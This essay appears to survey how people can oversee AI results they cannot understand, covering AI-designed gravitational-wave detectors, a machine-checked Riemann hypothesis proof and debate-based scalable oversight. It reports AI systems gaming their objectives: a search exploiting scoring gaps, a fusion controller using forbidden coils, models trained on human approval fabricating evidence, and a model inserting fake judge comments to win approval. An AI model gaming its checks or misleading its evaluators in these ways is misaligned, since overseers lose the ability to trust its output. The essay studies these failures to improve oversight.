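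Krenn and Champion argue that when a machine's design beats every human one, it must contain ideas that people can learn. But a design with 187 settings could be better because many small adjustments happen to work well together, in which case there would be no general idea to learn. The sudden jumps in the scores, and the two-laser layout that most of the designs share, are some evidence that the search was finding general strategies at least some of the time.

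### Checking a design by simulation

Physicists can check a design's score without understanding the design, but the check can fail if the score or the simulator is flawed. When Urania's score covered fewer than 100 frequencies, the search often produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive only in very narrow bands around the frequencies that Finesse tested. Finesse had calculated every value correctly, but the researchers had assumed that a detector sensitive at the tested frequencies would also be sensitive between them, which was false for these designs.

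In this report's terms, the assigned problem was to find a detector that works across a range of frequencies, and the pursued problem was to do well at a short list of them. The overseers understood the assigned problem, so they could spot the difference by calculating the sensitivity at other frequencies, without knowing how the designs produced such narrow peaks.

Another flaw arose because the main search's score did not include thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. When the researchers calculated this noise for their simplified designs, they found that the short cavities made it unacceptably high. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam and so reduces the noise, and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

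Dharna and colleagues describe a similar omission with real equipment. A program learned to control the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, and kept it stable with magnetic coils intended for another purpose. The physicists knew not to use the coils that way, but the program's objective didn't include this restriction. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the developers not to do it again. The developers took those coils out of the program's control and retrained it.

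Krenn and Champion point out that people can verify the detector designs with tools that don't depend on the program that found them. That is true of Finesse, which existed long before Urania. But Urania also used Finesse to score millions of settings, so if Finesse contained an error that made certain designs score too well, the search would tend to find those designs, and checking them with Finesse would not reveal the error. Dharna and colleagues warn more generally that an optimiser can learn to exploit a simulator. A serious error is less likely because Finesse is the standard tool in the field, but it is hard to rule one out for layouts unlike anything people have built.

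A second simulator would help most if different people had written it from different assumptions. Krenn (2025), a conference abstract, presents a faster simulator that closely follows Finesse. Comparing the two could reveal programming mistakes, but it would reveal little about physics that both leave out.

The researchers also tested whether small manufacturing errors would ruin the three simplified designs. They changed settings by 1% or 0.1%, one at a time, then retuned the lasers and other adjustable parts. This recovered most of the lost sensitivity, although a few components would need very precise manufacture. These results are useful to an engineer even without an explanation of the design. They would help less if a finished detector performed badly because of something the simulator doesn't include, since the engineers would then have to work out which part was at fault.

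### Faster searches and the first experiments

Later work has mostly made the search faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) describes training a neural network to imitate Finesse, which is slow. The network first learned from a million random designs. The researchers then used it to search for better ones, checked the results in Finesse, and trained it again on those results, five times in all. On a three-by-three grid, this method found a design about 200 times as sensitive as the one found by direct optimisation with Finesse, and took about 26 hours instead of five days. On the smallest grid, direct optimisation still found the better design.

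The repeated checks matter because a search will exploit the network's errors, just as Urania exploited the gaps between frequencies. Checking in Finesse exposes those errors, and retraining corrects some of them. The method still depends on Finesse being right. It is also only a demonstration so far, because Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fixed the basic layout, which they say limited them to rediscovering known kinds of detector.

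AI systems have also started to improve the search method. In *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026), agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 repeatedly rewrote the procedure for choosing a starting design and improving it. On eight layouts that the agents had not seen, the average error score was 54.9% lower than with the best standard optimiser, though all the work was done in simulation.

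The procedure they arrived at is easy to follow. It tests 64 starting designs, keeps four of the best and four that differ widely, runs each for three minutes, continues the best two for longer, and spends the remaining time on one. It also takes smaller steps as time runs out. People can therefore understand exactly how the system found a detector without understanding why the detector works. An AI system that explained only its method would not answer Krenn's question. Klimesch (2026) argues in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that physicists will need new tools to analyse such designs. Krenn and Champion hope for AI teachers that could explain them.

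According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, nobody has built any of the detectors that Urania designed. The group suggests testing the main ideas in a small prototype at Caltech's 40-metre laboratory.

Experimenters have got further with a cheaper design from another of the Krenn group's programs. The program proposed a new way to entangle photons that had never interacted, meaning that the photons share a single quantum state. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was "convinced that it must be wrong". The group confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and the design worked. Physicists still have to rely on a simulator for the gravitational-wave detectors, and the simulator might leave something out. Mathematicians can avoid this problem, because a proof doesn't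 depend on a model of the physical world and a computer can check every step.

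## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, went unproved from 1859 until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had developed it with the company's Claude model. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and came without a readable paper. Within a day, volunteers had established that the proof was correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

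The Riemann hypothesis is close to the best case for overseers who don't understand an answer. Mathematicians had known about the problem for 167 years, agreed on what would solve it, and had a reliable way to check a proof.

Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he describes the mathematics in the note only in fragments, credits Claude with the decisive idea, and says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Claude had already made progress on a related problem in August, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary prose is 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge called his earlier figure of more than 250,000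 pages a "joke" the Monday after he gave it. He had also written that this version was too unreadable to publish. Reading 60,000 pages at ten a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics, would take over sixteen years.

The Lean code is no easier to read. It fills more than 175,000 files, and only one contains comments, as Jay (2026) notes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

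### What the hypothesis claims

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For one million, the formula gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error at one million cannot be more than about 550, and this bound grows only slightly faster than the square root of the given number. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

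Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which takes one complex number and returns another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, whose positions determine how far the primes deviate from the estimate. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½ and so lie on one vertical line.

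Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain, already contained this statement before anyone had a proof. With a comment added to each line, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
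    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then its real part is 1/2
```

### How a computer checks the proof

Lean's *kernel* is a small program that checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2j and 2k, then their sum is 2j + 2k, which equals 2(j + k), so it is even. The step from 2j + 2k to 2(j + k) uses the rule that ab + ac = a(b + c). The kernel puts 2, j and k into the rule and confirms that the result matches the step. If the proof had 2(j × k) instead of 2(j + k), the result would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

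The kernel can do this without any information about why the step is useful or who thought of it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has far more steps, but the kernel handles each one in the same mechanical way, so nobody had to read 17 million lines to find out whether they were valid. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that one checker took just over three minutes to get through nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on a large computer (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

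In the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

### What people still have to check

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the theorem as written. It cannot establish that the theorem as written is the one people meant.

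Suppose mathematicians ask an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone writes the goal in Lean like this:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ p ≤ q ∧ q ≤ p + 2
```

In words, however large a number N is, there are primes p and q above it, with q at least p and at most p + 2. This allows p and q to be the same prime, such as 11 and 11, so the system only has to prove that there is always a larger prime, which Euclid did more than 2,000 years ago. Someone who tests the statement only on twin primes, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19, would not notice the error, because those pairs fit too. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would settle nothing about twin primes. Replacing the last two conditions with `q = p + 2` would fix the goal.

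The system here was assigned a problem about twin primes, but it pursued the literal statement written in Lean. A search for any proof the kernel accepts will tend to find an easy one.

Mistakes that make the formal statement false are usually less harmful. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it, and failed attempts may lead someone to notice the mistake.

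An early version of the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1, which could have made it false. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statement clause by clause, explains why the exclusion is there. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it one, about −0.977. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false, since 1 is not ½, and a system could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Since the value isn't 0, the exclusion made no difference.

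The definitions behind a statement matter as much as its wording. If a collection of Lean code defined its own `riemannZeta` to always equal 1, the hypothesis would look the same but be trivially true, because there would be no zeros. To rule this out, the volunteers used two tools to compare the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version, including the definitions each relies on. Experts had examined Mathlib's version carefully, so people had relatively little left to read. Artificial Wasteland counts about twenty lines, including the statements of four further theorems.

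Other theorems require much more reading. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem and one of Buzzard's examples, currently relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. But this is not strong evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove.

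The Riemann hypothesis was easy to oversee partly because people had spent years building the concepts it needs. If an AI system proved a theorem about concepts it had invented, the statement could be as hard to understand as the proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage.

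The overseers also need to know what a proof assumes. An *axiom* is something Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in one line. Sutherland found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these makes it possible to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Finally, the checker itself could be wrong. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he built a checker called con-leche in response. It comes with a proof that it can never accept a false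 theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

That checker accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's own kernel and several other checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so an error would have to get past all of them. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so they were not completely independent of the system that helped write the proof. This matters less because dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same result, and Sutherland published the files so that anyone can repeat the checks.

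### When the code and the paper disagree

A formal proof can also come with a written one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and a formal proof in Lean when it announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds. Readers may naturally assume that the Lean code confirms the paper.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean code can prove a theorem without guaranteeing that the written argument for it works. In the paper it examines, one lemma controls the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and uses a different calculation. Another estimate differs from its Lean version in both form and argument. The Lean code does show that the theorem is true, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the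 paper is wrong.

They illustrate this with a small experiment. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted it, and someone who saw only that result could easily have concluded that the original argument was right.

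So when a system both solves a problem and explains its solution, the explanation is not trustworthy just because the solution has passed a check.

The same caution applies to the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October. Buzzard counts 722 papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" might still be misled. (A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.)

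In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof about the Euler equations, a simplified model of fluids, because its human authors had written a readable paper. A stronger version of the Navier–Stokes result came second, because its strategy was clear but its paper needed more work. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

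Length alone doesn't make a proof unreadable in this sense. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, released earlier in 2026, has 13 million lines, but Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it follows a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. People can learn the ideas from that account and use the code only to be certain that the proof is correct, whereas Alpöge's proof has no such account.

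### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In *After Math* (2026), written about the September result, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof nobody can understand is an answer but not a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas, but AI makes it possible to have a logical proof that is not intelligible.

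De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proof provides certainty, and they point out that a brilliant argument with gaps can also hold a field back. They claim that a real solution needs both certainty and understanding. They note that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, says it wants a proof because a proof gives both.

De Toffoli and Duede also argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proof is special because anyone can in principle check it without trusting somebody else's word. That seems to count against a proof that only a computer can work through.

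But it isn't clear that readable proofs do much better on this point. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in it. Most mathematicians would have had to take an expert's word for a proof of that length. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a Lean check themselves, although they then have to trust the software.

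Others think that certainty is enough to begin with. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof first and wrote that they looked forward to others explaining its ideas. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available and expects it to take years to extract the ideas. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, goes further and sees complaints about unreadable AI proofs as moving the goalposts, because each time a program passes a test of intelligence, people decide that the test wasn't the real one. Letovsky also suggests that an unreadable proof may have an equivalent that people could follow, and that the remedy then is to look for it.

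The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". Both sides agree that the theorem is true, and nobody objects to having an explanation. The more important question is what people can do while they wait for one.

People can use the theorem even if no one understands why it is true. Results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. Maier mentions that volunteers have already combined Alpöge's code with an older formal proof to prove Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be.

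Mathematicians cannot yet use the ideas in the proof, however. Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians expect the same to be true of broader families, and Alpöge hopes the method will extend to some of them. Other mathematicians have little basis for judging whether it will until they understand the method. Similarly, people could confirm Eric Lu's factor of RSA-260 but could not tell what it meant for encryption.

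An answer may also reduce the incentive to find an explanation. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well, so Tao thought the bare answer would change little in practice. Much of the problem's value lay in what the field would learn by solving it. This worry seems weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because the bare answer is useful and many people are still trying to understand the proof.

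### Attempts to produce a readable proof

The first attempts to shorten the code had little success. Jay describes a volunteer project, rh-trim, that used software to delete everything the final theorems didn't need. The software could remove only about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

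On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite of the proof. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with documentation and guides. The compact edition builds in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirms that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and passes every check.

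The proof shrank by more than 99% in five days, which is good evidence that most of its original length was unnecessary. Letovsky suggests that, given a shared library of known concepts, a proof is easier to understand the shorter it is. That may be broadly right, but Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need explanation that isn't required for a kernel to check the proof.

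Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This assumes the original was 250,000 pages long. With Alpöge's corrected figure, the estimate falls to about 310 pages. Neither number is reliable, because the compact edition probably fits more into each line.

Other people have tried to work out the structure of the argument. An online guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides it into fourteen components and summarises it in three stages:

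1. Take a certain sum over the primes that measures how far they stray from the estimate. The proof shows that there are always long stretches, as far out as one likes, where this sum stays below a low limit.
2. A zero to the right of the vertical line would eventually push the sum over the limit in such a stretch. So there are no zeros to the right.
3. The non-trivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left either, so they must all be on it.

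The second and third stages use well-understood methods, so people who have followed them can explain why the limit established in the first stage proves the hypothesis. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory. Its central idea is a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and the chain gets longer as the sum includes more primes. No one can yet explain, in a form others can follow, why the limit holds. The physicists who studied Urania's detectors could similarly explain some parts but not the whole.

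Rubinstein has written a more detailed 265-page draft with the help of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It is meant to present the proof for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory. The 22 November version reduces the hard first stage to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright, so it can serve as a guide to the proof but cannot yet replace the Lean code.

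Alpöge plans to write a proper account and expects the argument to become much simpler. Tao notes that there is at least a human author to consult, though that author is still learning parts of the proof. Tao would also like AI to be used for this kind of work. Tao (2026), *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invites readers to use AI to explore another problem about zeros in a way that improves human understanding instead of replacing it.

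AI systems will probably write much of any readable version. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the Lean check guarantees the theorem but not an explanation of it. The online guide partly deals with this by linking each step to the code and by having the kernel check separately that the first stage implies the theorem. Readers can then be sure that the parts connect, even if they can't follow everything inside them. For the rest, they have to judge an explanation written by a system that may understand the subject better than they do.

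## Judging answers to questions the judge cannot answer

Most answers, unlike formal proofs, cannot be checked mechanically. A person has to judge, for example, whether a company should interview a candidate.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods intended to let people supervise AI systems on questions those people could not answer themselves. The best-studied method is *debate*. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge.

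Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people approve wrong answers, this process rewards the model for giving them.

### When training rewards persuasion

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes errors more convincing. One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a short program. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, which they could read, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer:

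| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval, based on people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted approval, based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but the reading model invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

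These results have serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passages. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead. They then reran the training for one of the two reading setups with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour did not appear. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

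So the figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary training. They are more relevant to an overseer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because that overseer is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the passage.

### How a debate works

In a debate, two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Whatever one gains, the other loses. Neither has an assigned side, so both may give the same answer. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

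Suppose that the question is what 1,024 numbers add up to, and that the judge has no time to add them. Alice, one of the systems, says 51,300. Bob, the other, says 51,200, which is right. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice has to say what each half of the list adds up to. She says 25,700 for the first 512 numbers and 25,600 for the rest. The judge confirms that these make 51,300.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob has added up both, and he points to the first.
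3. Alice splits that half into two groups of 256, and Bob again points to a group whose total is wrong.
4. After ten halvings, only one number is left. Alice has to claim, say, that the 389th number is 150. The judge looks at the list and sees that it is 50.

The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one number. Alice could have spread her error over many entries, but that would only have given Bob more errors to choose from. If her total had been right, she could have given the true figure every time, and Bob would have had no error to expose. A list of about a million numbers would need only twenty halvings.

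In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to everyday work. One AI system writes a large software change, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. They argue over smaller and smaller details until the dispute depends on which version of a library the live software uses. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

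A judge can sometimes settle a point without knowing what the words mean. If both sides agree that every zorb is a blick and every blick is green, the judge can rule that every zorb is green, but still won't understand the answer. Irving and colleagues make this argument with an example from advanced algebra, but they admit that it may leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

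### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result about an idealised judge, a computer program limited to *polynomial time*, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The difficulty of the questions it can decide depends on the help it gets.

With a single adviser, it can decide the questions in a class called *NP*. These are yes-or-no questions where, if the answer is yes, there is evidence that the judge can check quickly. Whether 8,051 has a factor below 90 is an easy example, because the adviser can say "83" and the judge can divide. If H(q, x) stands for the judge's verdict on question q after seeing evidence x, the answer is yes when

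∃x H(q, x),

meaning that there is some x that makes the judge say yes.

With a debate between two perfect players, the same judge can decide every question in *PSPACE*. These are the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The answer is yes when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

Alice can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge ends up agreeing with her whatever Bob says.

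In the board game Go, a strong program can name the best move, but a novice cannot tell whether it is the best. If two strong programs play the game out from there, the novice only has to count the score at the end. Working out which player would win with perfect play, in a game with a limited number of turns, is a PSPACE problem.

Debate also needs little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem a debate can decide, the number of checks the judge has to make can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size. Likewise, doubling the length of the list of numbers adds only one halving.

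The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that a guarantee for a human judge has to include how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If a judge gets each of the eleven checks in the example right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the judge gets all eleven right only about 57% of the time.

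Debate also depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say only experiments can show where this is true.

### Experiments with people and models as judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging experiment with human judges. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. The debaters could read it, and could show the judges quotations that a tool had checked against the text. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

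| Help given to the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the story scored 89%, and human judges who heard a debate did almost as well. AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the single adviser more persuasive. This supports the central claim, since persuasive skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

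But these debaters' advantage over their judges was mainly better access to the facts. An overseer who can see all the evidence and still can't work out the answer needs a different kind of help. The single adviser was also a weak comparison, because a real adviser would usually recommend the answer it thought was right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 507 people in five experiments. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and about half the judges started with a false belief. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser produced no improvement.

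That is a real improvement, but guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The debate mostly corrected people's mistaken beliefs. Weighted votes among several judges were more accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% correct. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the difference there was small enough to be due to chance.

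In tests of AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%. The effect on AI judges matters because people have too little time to judge every answer during training, so AI would have to judge most of them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) help explain why results vary. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

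In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. People with automation bias make a similar mistake. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic helps only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge finds out whether that information is true.

Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This does not fit well with the theory, in which longer exchanges let the judge decide harder questions. Perhaps these judges were strong enough to use a single criticism without further help.

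*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that explanation. The researchers went further and trained a Gemini model by debate. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

When training on mathematics problems depended only on the judge's approval, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to win approval by inserting comments that posed as coming from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90% of its solutions.

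In the debate version, the same model was also trained as a critic, with a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level, while a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The two-point gain from debate is modest, but the stability may matter more. Without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when a model had started to get worse, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

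When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, a rebuttal from the solver helped. The rebuttal may matter more when the judge can't assess a criticism on its own.

With no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They also told it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will manipulate its judge unless something restrains it.

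The researchers could see all this only because mathematics problems have known answers to compare with. They don't know whether debate would work as well on questions without clear answers, where a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the dispute about the 1,024 numbers because he could work out which half was wrong. If he had known only that the total was wrong, he would have had to guess at each step. With a single false entry, his chance of reaching it would have been 1 in 1,024.

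In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of the debate method with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but report that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They named this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Factoring is a clear example. Long before Eric Lu posted a factor of RSA-260, a quick test could show that the number was not prime, but the test does not reveal any factors. Suppose that, before any factor was known, Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows from the test that one of these claims is false, but not which one. He guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten more, and he guesses again. After about 130 rounds he will almost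 certainly have reached a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will seem to have been right.

In this case, Bob could ask the judge to run the quick test. The worry is long arguments in which the debaters have good reason to think something is wrong but have no simple test that would convince the judge.

Making Alice write out her whole argument in small steps would not always help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version detailed enough for people to judge may be far too long even for an AI system to produce. A debate therefore covers only a few parts of an argument, so a hidden flaw can go unnoticed.

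In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a partial solution. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then has to choose a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and her reward depends on how wrong Bob's estimate was.

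If Alice made her false claim about RSA-260 under these rules, Bob could give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she will usually choose a range without it, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, he can give each part a 1% chance, and his error shrinks to about one point. Alice earns very little and doesn't refute Bob's view that the number isn't prime.

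The rules also protect an honest Alice. If Bob gives a low probability to a part that is true, she can choose that part and say his probability is too low. Later rounds carry larger rewards and the last round depends on human judgement, so Bob cannot gain by lying in every round.

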